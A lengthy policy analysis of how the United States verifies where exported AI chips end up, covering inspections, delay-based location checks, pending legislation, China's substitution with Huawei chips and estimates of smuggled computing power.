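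Inspectors can test a sample of machines instead of every one. If 25 of a data centre's 250 servers were dummies, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 3% of the time, provided the inspector picks the sample. But the inspector also needs to know what should be there. BIS's files show what exporters have shipped over the years, not what a site holds now, and its ordinary recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs.

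BIS has also been poor at following up. The inspector general examined 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in the case system. BIS took 706 days to put one company on the watch list. Sanctions on Russia had sharply increased the workload, so these figures may be worse than usual.

However, the same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found similar problems with China and Hong Kong. Of 642 post-shipment verifications from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. The 23 shipments were worth only $1.75 million, roughly the price of five AI servers, so the audit does not show that BIS neglected large chip orders.

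### Whether BIS has enough inspectors

BIS had a budget of $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). Kessler told a House committee that the enforcement unit received $122 million of this, which paid for 299 positions (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The unit had 25 officials stationed abroad, up from the 12 export control officers that Axios reported a year earlier (*BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025).

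For the following year, the administration asked Congress for $450 million, including $301 million for enforcement. That would pay for 669 enforcement positions, 65 of them abroad. Kessler said the unit's resources were "spread too thin". The two audits support him, though agency heads who want more money usually say this.

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them, or about 135 each if there were 12 officers. The inspector general compares the 174 verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024 with nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one check for every 10,000. When the Russia audit made a similar comparison, BIS objected that most US exports fall outside its authority or, like farm products, pose little risk. The objection is fair, and for AI chips it is better to compare checks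 with the number of data centres.

Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects, so visiting each one twice a year would take 234 inspections. If each inspection took five times as long as an average end-use check, the work would occupy about nine officers, more than a third of those BIS has abroad, to cover one type of product in one country. BIS could manage regular visits to the largest sites, but it could not count every chip. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary alone imported about 136,000 chips, enough for 17,000 eight-chip servers. At five minutes per server, one inspector would need 35 working weeks to check them all. Small resellers and shell companies are even harder to inspect because they can disappear between visits.

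BIS also wants larger fines. Peters (2026), who runs its enforcement arm, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum civil penalty is too low to deter violations. The maximum is either a fixed amount, now about $374,000, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Peters compared the fixed amount with the maximum of about $1.2 million for violations of the arms export rules. Raising the fixed amount would make little difference for AI servers, because twice the transaction's value is already the higher limit for any sale above $187,000, and a single eight-chip server costs more than that.

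BIS increased civil and criminal penalties from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the largest civil cases it cites involve chip-design software and chipmaking equipment, not AI chips.

### Auditors, cameras and return requests

Private auditors could take over some of this work. Under a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, BIS would accredit auditors to compare purchase orders, shipping records and warehouse logs with the servers on site. The auditors could also review whether exporters had vetted their customers. No such accreditation scheme exists yet. Document checks would mostly catch careless companies, because a smuggler can forge all the documents.

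An auditor could also inspect a data centre by video, which costs less than travelling there. A dishonest operator might show AI-generated footage of a server room that doesn't exist. The auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

A more unusual proposal is for BIS to pick a few serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. An owner who had sold them to a buyer in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS would first need a registry of chips and their owners, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

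Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests and on-site inspections as highly effective and video as moderately effective. These ratings are their own judgement, not the results of tests.

### How signal delay limits a chip's location

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that people can fake the signals and that the signals often do not get through data centre walls. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

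A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret cryptographic key that is unique to it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets an answer after 6 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so

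maximum distance = 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and even the southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. The chip therefore cannot be in either place, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, which would raise the limit to 900 kilometres.

A slow response proves much less than a fast one. A delay of 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server that queried it, so the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor on a congested connection. A regulator that treated every slow response as evidence of smuggling would accuse many honest operators.

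The method is also imprecise. The 600-kilometre circle includes Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so the response does not show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, although moving it between them can require a licence. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area down, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, but indirect routes and network congestion make the result less precise. Ruling out China is hardest for chips near its border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the border, so a landmark there would need a response within 1.4 milliseconds.

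A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but cannot make it travel faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed cables could make a distant chip seem closer. This would defeat a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one that relies only on the speed-of-light limit. A smuggler could defeat either system by taking over a landmark or by extracting the chip's key, which would let another computer reply in its place.

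Location checks also require the chips to be running and connected. Chips in a shipping container or warehouse cannot respond, and many of the alleged diversions took place at that stage. A missing response can still be useful if somebody knows which chips should have responded by now, which again requires a registry.

The cost is small, with even the highest estimate below the price of 50 AI servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmarks, although it relies on the same earlier study.

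Estimates of how long it would take vary more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put it at two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is realistic. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100.

### What Nvidia's software adds

Nvidia now requires cloud companies in several regions to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A program that the operator installs on its servers reports which chips are present and how they are performing. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, its use was optional, and the company presented it mainly as a way to keep chips running efficiently.

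The service can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Nvidia offers this check, called attestation, for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The Malaysian cloud company could still report its 2,000 H200s through Fleet Intelligence, but Nvidia would have less assurance that the reports were true.

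Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that optional software may do little against smugglers. Nvidia's new contract terms partly solve this problem because a partner that stops reporting can lose its supply. The terms do not help when a distributor resells servers to a company that has no contract with Nvidia.

Some customers worry about security. China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over its chips' verification functions, and it was unclear whether Nvidia could disable chips remotely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia says the tracking software is not a hidden function, since customers install it themselves. Cloud companies may also dislike showing a supplier in real time how busy they are, especially if that supplier decides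 who gets scarce chips first.

### Why a chip's location does not reveal its user

A delay check measures how far the chip is from the landmark, so it can't show where the customer is. If a developer in Beijing rents chips in Johor, the chips respond to the landmark in Singapore just as quickly as they would if a local bank were renting them. The table shows what three kinds of check would reveal about the Malaysian cloud company's 2,000 H200s.

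| What happens to the chips | Inspection of the site | Delay check | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank rents them | All present | All nearby | The bank |
| A Beijing developer rents 800 directly | All present | All nearby | The developer |
| A Beijing developer rents 800 through a Singaporean reseller | All present | All nearby | Only the reseller |
| The owner sends 800 to Shenzhen and installs dummies | Dummies, if the inspector tests them | 800 chips silent or too far away | Possibly invented customers |

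Better location technology would therefore help with smuggling but not with the remote access that BIS restricted in November 2026.

### Records of customers and their computing

To find out who uses the chips, an auditor has to look at the cloud company's accounts. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing each customer receives, based on billing records and logs that show which chips the company assigned to whom. For each customer, the company would calculate

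total operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds in use × number of chips

and report the results twice a year.

This total would show whether a customer could have trained a large model, but not whether the cloud company had complied with the November rule. The rule limits how much computing power Chinese customers can access at one time, so the auditor needs the daily logs as well as the invoices.

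Customers can also divide their work among several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, much as banks do to detect fraud. The companies would be telling competitors about their clients, so they would need strict rules about what they could share.

Establishing what the customer is doing is harder. An auditor can compare the stated purpose with the customer's ordinary business and ask, for example, why a small retailer needs 3,000 chips. A front company with a more plausible business would pass, and Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak. Looking at the customer's programs and data would reveal more but would also expose trade secrets and personal information, and few banks or hospitals would rent computing power on those terms.

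### Companies that would profit from more checks

Some of the strongest support for verification comes from companies that would be paid to carry it out. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) argues for building checks into data centres from the start and for giving outside overseers a permanent role. The consultancy already has such a role at KAUST, a Saudi university whose supercomputer uses US chips under BIS licence conditions. Its team also helped design G42's security controls while at another firm. Alvarez & Marsal discloses both facts and asks readers to take them into account.

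Alvarez & Marsal cites the KAUST and G42 projects as evidence that its approach works, pointing to the KAUST supercomputer's place among the world's fastest and the AI models G42 has produced. These results show that strict controls need not slow a data centre down, but they don't show whether the controls kept prohibited users out. The consultancy also concedes that both projects had unusual advantages, including individually negotiated licence conditions.

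ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that delay checks will become the main way of monitoring chips. GeoComply sells location-checking technology. Private auditors would have a conflict of interest if the companies they audited chose and paid them. BIS could reduce this conflict by assigning the auditors itself.

### What Malaysia and Singapore enforce

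US officials have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore. They can ask to visit a data centre, and BIS can punish a refusal by cutting off supplies. But only the local authorities can search a warehouse or stop a lorry, and they act under their own laws.

Malaysia requires permits for US AI chips under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Companies must notify the government at least 30 days before they export, tranship or transit the chips, so officials have time to ask about the buyer. Malaysia can then prosecute someone under its own law for sending servers to China without a permit. But the requirement relies on exporters to declare what they ship, and a smuggler can label the servers as something else.

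Singapore Customs enforces the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which requires permits for goods on Singapore's own control list. A chip that needs a US licence is not automatically on that list. The government has said it expects companies to take other countries' export rules into account where they apply, but that it has no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral rules. Singapore's police can still investigate false statements to suppliers, as they have in the server fraud case.

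A government can take on wider duties by agreement. BIS says the United States has signed trade agreements requiring several countries to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcement. Local officials still need laws, staff and import records to act, and Malaysia evidently lacked at least the records.

### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory. The bipartisan Chip Security Act would require companies to have a way to detect the diversion of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

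According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic on-site audits, rather than prescribing delay checks, and would give it up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who acknowledges having no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. If Commerce chose only scheduled audits, the law would add little protection against warehouses staged for inspectors.

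The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The researchers' prototype and Nvidia's own software make his account plausible.

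Nvidia has said that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supporting the bill of that name, says the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This addresses the fear that Washington could switch off a foreign data centre, but new software on a chip could still contain a flaw that hackers can use.

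On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The House had not yet voted.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the reporters that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny licences for those chips, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from making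 exceptions.

The defence bill would also require the Commerce Department to make companies obtain licences for remote access to AI chips. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to regulate such access but not require it to. Under the defence bill, a future administration could not withdraw the November rule without replacing it.

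## Chinese-made chips as a local substitute

Chinese companies can also respond to the controls by replacing foreign chips with domestic ones, which is the second meaning of localised sourcing. Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips, is the largest Chinese supplier. Its smaller rivals include Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. The Chinese government has pushed companies to switch, even from Nvidia chips that the United States allows them to buy.

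### How China restricts US chips

In September 2025, China's cyberspace regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within US export limits, so the only obstacle to buying it was Chinese policy.

Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government was drafting a plan, worth about $295 billion, for a national network of AI data centres in which 80% of the technology would be Chinese. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center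 grid* (James, 2026) warned that China might not make enough chips to meet the 2028 target.

China has been less consistent about the H200. In early January 2026, officials reportedly asked companies to pause their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). Customs authorities then told their agents that the chips could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*. The government was also considering making Nvidia's customers buy domestic chips. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that the armed forces, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies were to remain barred even if imports resumed.

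By July, the government had begun rationing H200s. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get limited numbers for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

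That condition is hard to reconcile with US policy, because BIS by default refuses licences for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Hong Kong is one of the few places that could satisfy both governments, since US rules treat it as part of China while Chinese rules treat it as outside the mainland. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were stored there pending permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

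Later that month, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At around $30,000 each, that would be only about 80,000 chips. If the figure of 600,000 is right, Nvidia must have sold most of them earlier or not yet counted them as revenue.

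Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne also relays a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that complies with the US rules, worth over $35 billion in total at list price.

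### How the chips compare

The table uses TPP, the same measure of processing power as the US export rules.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 8,000 | Up to 144 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 |
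| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 54,000 | 288 | 8 |

Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth of the B300's. The 950DT comes closer on memory bandwidth, with half the B300's. Huawei has brought forward the next version, the 960DT, to early 2027 (Thompson, 2026, *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*). If it doubles the 950's processing power, as Huawei plans, it will roughly match the H200.

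Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which would make them equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Epoch AI's assumption predates the increase, the B300 is now considerably better value.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, links 8,192. Together, those 8,192 chips have the processing power of about 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks. However, all the chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at once, while messages between distant chips in a SuperPoD pass through shared links that can become congested. Epoch AI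 notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this matters.

The larger systems also use more electricity. Industry estimates from 2025 put Huawei's CloudMatrix at about 560 kilowatts and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at about 145. CloudMatrix performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and the rack about 180, so CloudMatrix needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same work. The CloudMatrix figures are for the 910C, and the 950 may be more efficient.

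Software widens the gap. Developers have spent years writing and tuning programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, so an Ascend chip usually achieves a smaller share of its rated speed than an Nvidia chip does. Huawei has designed the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming, which should make it easier to adapt existing programs.

### Why serving a model is easier than training one

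Because chips that train a model together depend on each other's results, one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up the whole group. Requests to a finished model are separate, so smaller groups of chips can handle them independently.

Chips handle each request in two stages. They first process the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory bandwidth. They then produce the answer one token at a time, reading the model's active weights from memory for each token. A model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, stored at 8 bits each, requires 17 gigabytes per read. Memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second allows at most 235 of these reads a second, and 1.6 terabytes a second allows at most 94. Chips can share some of this reading between users, but bandwidth remains the main limit. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and the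 950DT for the second.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to serve its models. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Yet The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, a Huawei-led team said it had used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and usually takes much less computing than that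 first phase.

Chinese developers are now moving training onto domestic chips too (Shen, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

### A model trained entirely on Ascend chips

The best-documented case is Xing4.1-Preview, which the state-owned carrier China Telecom released in November 2026. The company trained it from start to finish on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's software, and published the weights and a 32-page technical report. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. It came third for coding and joint third for agent tasks in the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

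Faisal (2026) describes China Telecom's 285-billion-parameter model, trained entirely on Huawei chips, as the largest open-weight model of its kind (*China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*). But in July the food-delivery company Meituan had already presented LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model built without Nvidia hardware. It beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks (Udinmwen, 2026, *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*).

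These models prove that Ascend chips can train large, capable models. They do not prove that the chips can do it as cheaply or quickly as Nvidia's, and China Telecom had little choice, because China bars state-owned companies from buying H200s. Its cluster was also small by frontier standards. If the 8,192 chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, which is optimistic given Huawei's software, they would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁶ operations:

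8,192 × 7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (2.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 39 million seconds

Nor were the chips necessarily all Chinese. A teardown of a 910C found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output would provide the processing power of about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. These figures exclude other Chinese suppliers such as Cambricon, which was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 but competes with Huawei for the same factory capacity (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*).

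The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to run out in 2026. It divides Huawei's production by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
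|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM. This third accounts for more than 40% of the processing power because the 910C is faster than the 950. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggling from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls its estimate highly speculative.

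With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's expected output that year. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, its output rises to between 12 and 18 million, still well below Nvidia's expected output for 2028.

Chipmaking equipment is the other constraint. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can therefore fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that SMIC's newest process is unsuitable for large AI chips because too many would be defective.

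Simple arithmetic shows why size matters. If 70% of smartphone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work, and defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies is

yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

which gives about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre ones in the 950. Huawei probably made the dies smaller for this reason, at the cost of processing power. SMIC may still have enough capacity for the chips Huawei can equip with memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 forecast, expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year.

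Huawei is exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, though every chip it exports leaves one fewer for China. Foreign buyers could still be subject to US law, given BIS's May 2025 warning about certain Chinese-designed chips.

### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, the controls give Huawei customers it could not have won from Nvidia in open competition. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though he acknowledged that market data were hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Such a lead would be weak evidence of which chips Chinese companies would choose, because the US and Chinese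 governments were both restricting Nvidia's sales.

Customers may matter more to Huawei than the revenue they bring. When a leading developer trains a model on Ascend chips, it finds software faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the chips more attractive to the next developer. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way. Epoch AI thinks scarcity could start this process for Huawei, but says the process is at an early stage and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

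China was trying to develop its own chips long before October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on the Entity List. China also kept restricting Nvidia after the United States relaxed its policy in January 2026. The H200s stored in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the processing power of all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make this year, yet the government would rather leave them idle than let companies depend on them.

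This is good evidence that renewed sales would not stop substitution now. It is weaker evidence about the past, because years of US restrictions may have convinced Chinese officials that relying on Nvidia was dangerous. The controls probably sped up investment and software development.

Chinese chipmakers have not produced enough chips. Huawei can't meet demand even at higher prices, so sending it more customers does little to raise its output this year. In December 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on building it (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). MiniMax responded by redesigning the model to need less computing, which Yan said had made it 55 times as efficient as two months earlier.

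Export controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese chips, while controls on memory and equipment limit how many China can make. As long as memory is the bottleneck, relaxing the controls on high-bandwidth memory would help Huawei far more than a ban on H200s does.

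## Evidence on whether the arrangements serve the controls' aims

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies own or rent, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, customs records, indictments and press reports. They usually convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one and a B200 as about 2.5.

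H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so they undervalue chips that are better at running models than at training them. Chinese companies lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet the US limits. Those H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may run a trained model better than an H100 does.

### Computing power from each source

The fullest public breakdown is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), from the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk. It gives figures for all four sources in the same unit.

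| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Likely range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Chip companies' sales |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Press reports, indictments and a simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Production and company reports |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known data centres and a simulation |
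| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | Sum of the above |

Nearly all the legal imports were chips that needed no licence when Nvidia and AMD sold them. The figure excludes the H200s that BIS began to license in 2026. If the roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong in November all reached Chinese data centres, the figure would more than double.

A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and run China's models. It also reached about 2.8 million, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. The agreement is encouraging, but the second analyst admitted to much guesswork and warned that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

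A much higher estimate came in October 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls. The institute put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), US-designed chips would account for about 65% of the 2027 total. The increase since April is plausible, because Huawei's production this year and the H200s in Hong Kong would add almost 1.5 million.

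Some chips in these figures are easy to count twice. A chip that ByteDance rents in Johor adds to Malaysia's computing power in a count by location and to China's in a count by user. The table counts a Huawei processor as Chinese-made even if its memory was smuggled. Different researchers' estimates of smuggling cover the same chips, so only one estimate belongs in the total. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's, which is about 200,000 higher, would raise the total from 2.8 million to about 3 million.

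### How researchers estimate smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimate. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers who gave details averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Using press reports as well, it estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

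ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and treated every chip as an H100. It then simulated 2025 by drawing each uncertain quantity at random 200,000 times, which gave another 312,000. News of the Supermicro indictment alone had raised that result from 240,000, an increase of almost a third.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate the scale of chip smuggling into China by the end of 2025. The first started with allegations covering about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two methods should give similar answers because every smuggled chip has to leave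 a lawful supply chain and find a buyer. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI based it on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect 25% and 33% of cases respectively. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to hide. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the computing power in the list of allegations. Epoch AI counted about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips as missing because the company had imported at least 136,000 and Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the missing chips may have been in boxes or at a site that Nvidia did not visit.

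Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 64,000 chips. These are probably some of the same chips that appear in the indictments, so they should not be added to the 660,000.

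The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate than Epoch AI. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says the firm's data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That corresponds to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips are H200s, or 1.9 million if they are Blackwells, assuming the power figure excludes cooling. SemiAnalysis's estimate may be higher partly because it includes 2026.

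Much of SemiAnalysis's evidence is private. In the public part, China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. This ratio is limited evidence of diversion, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. A server sent through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. Prices are better evidence. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. These shipments cannot be licensed H200s, because BIS allows those to be shipped only from the United States.

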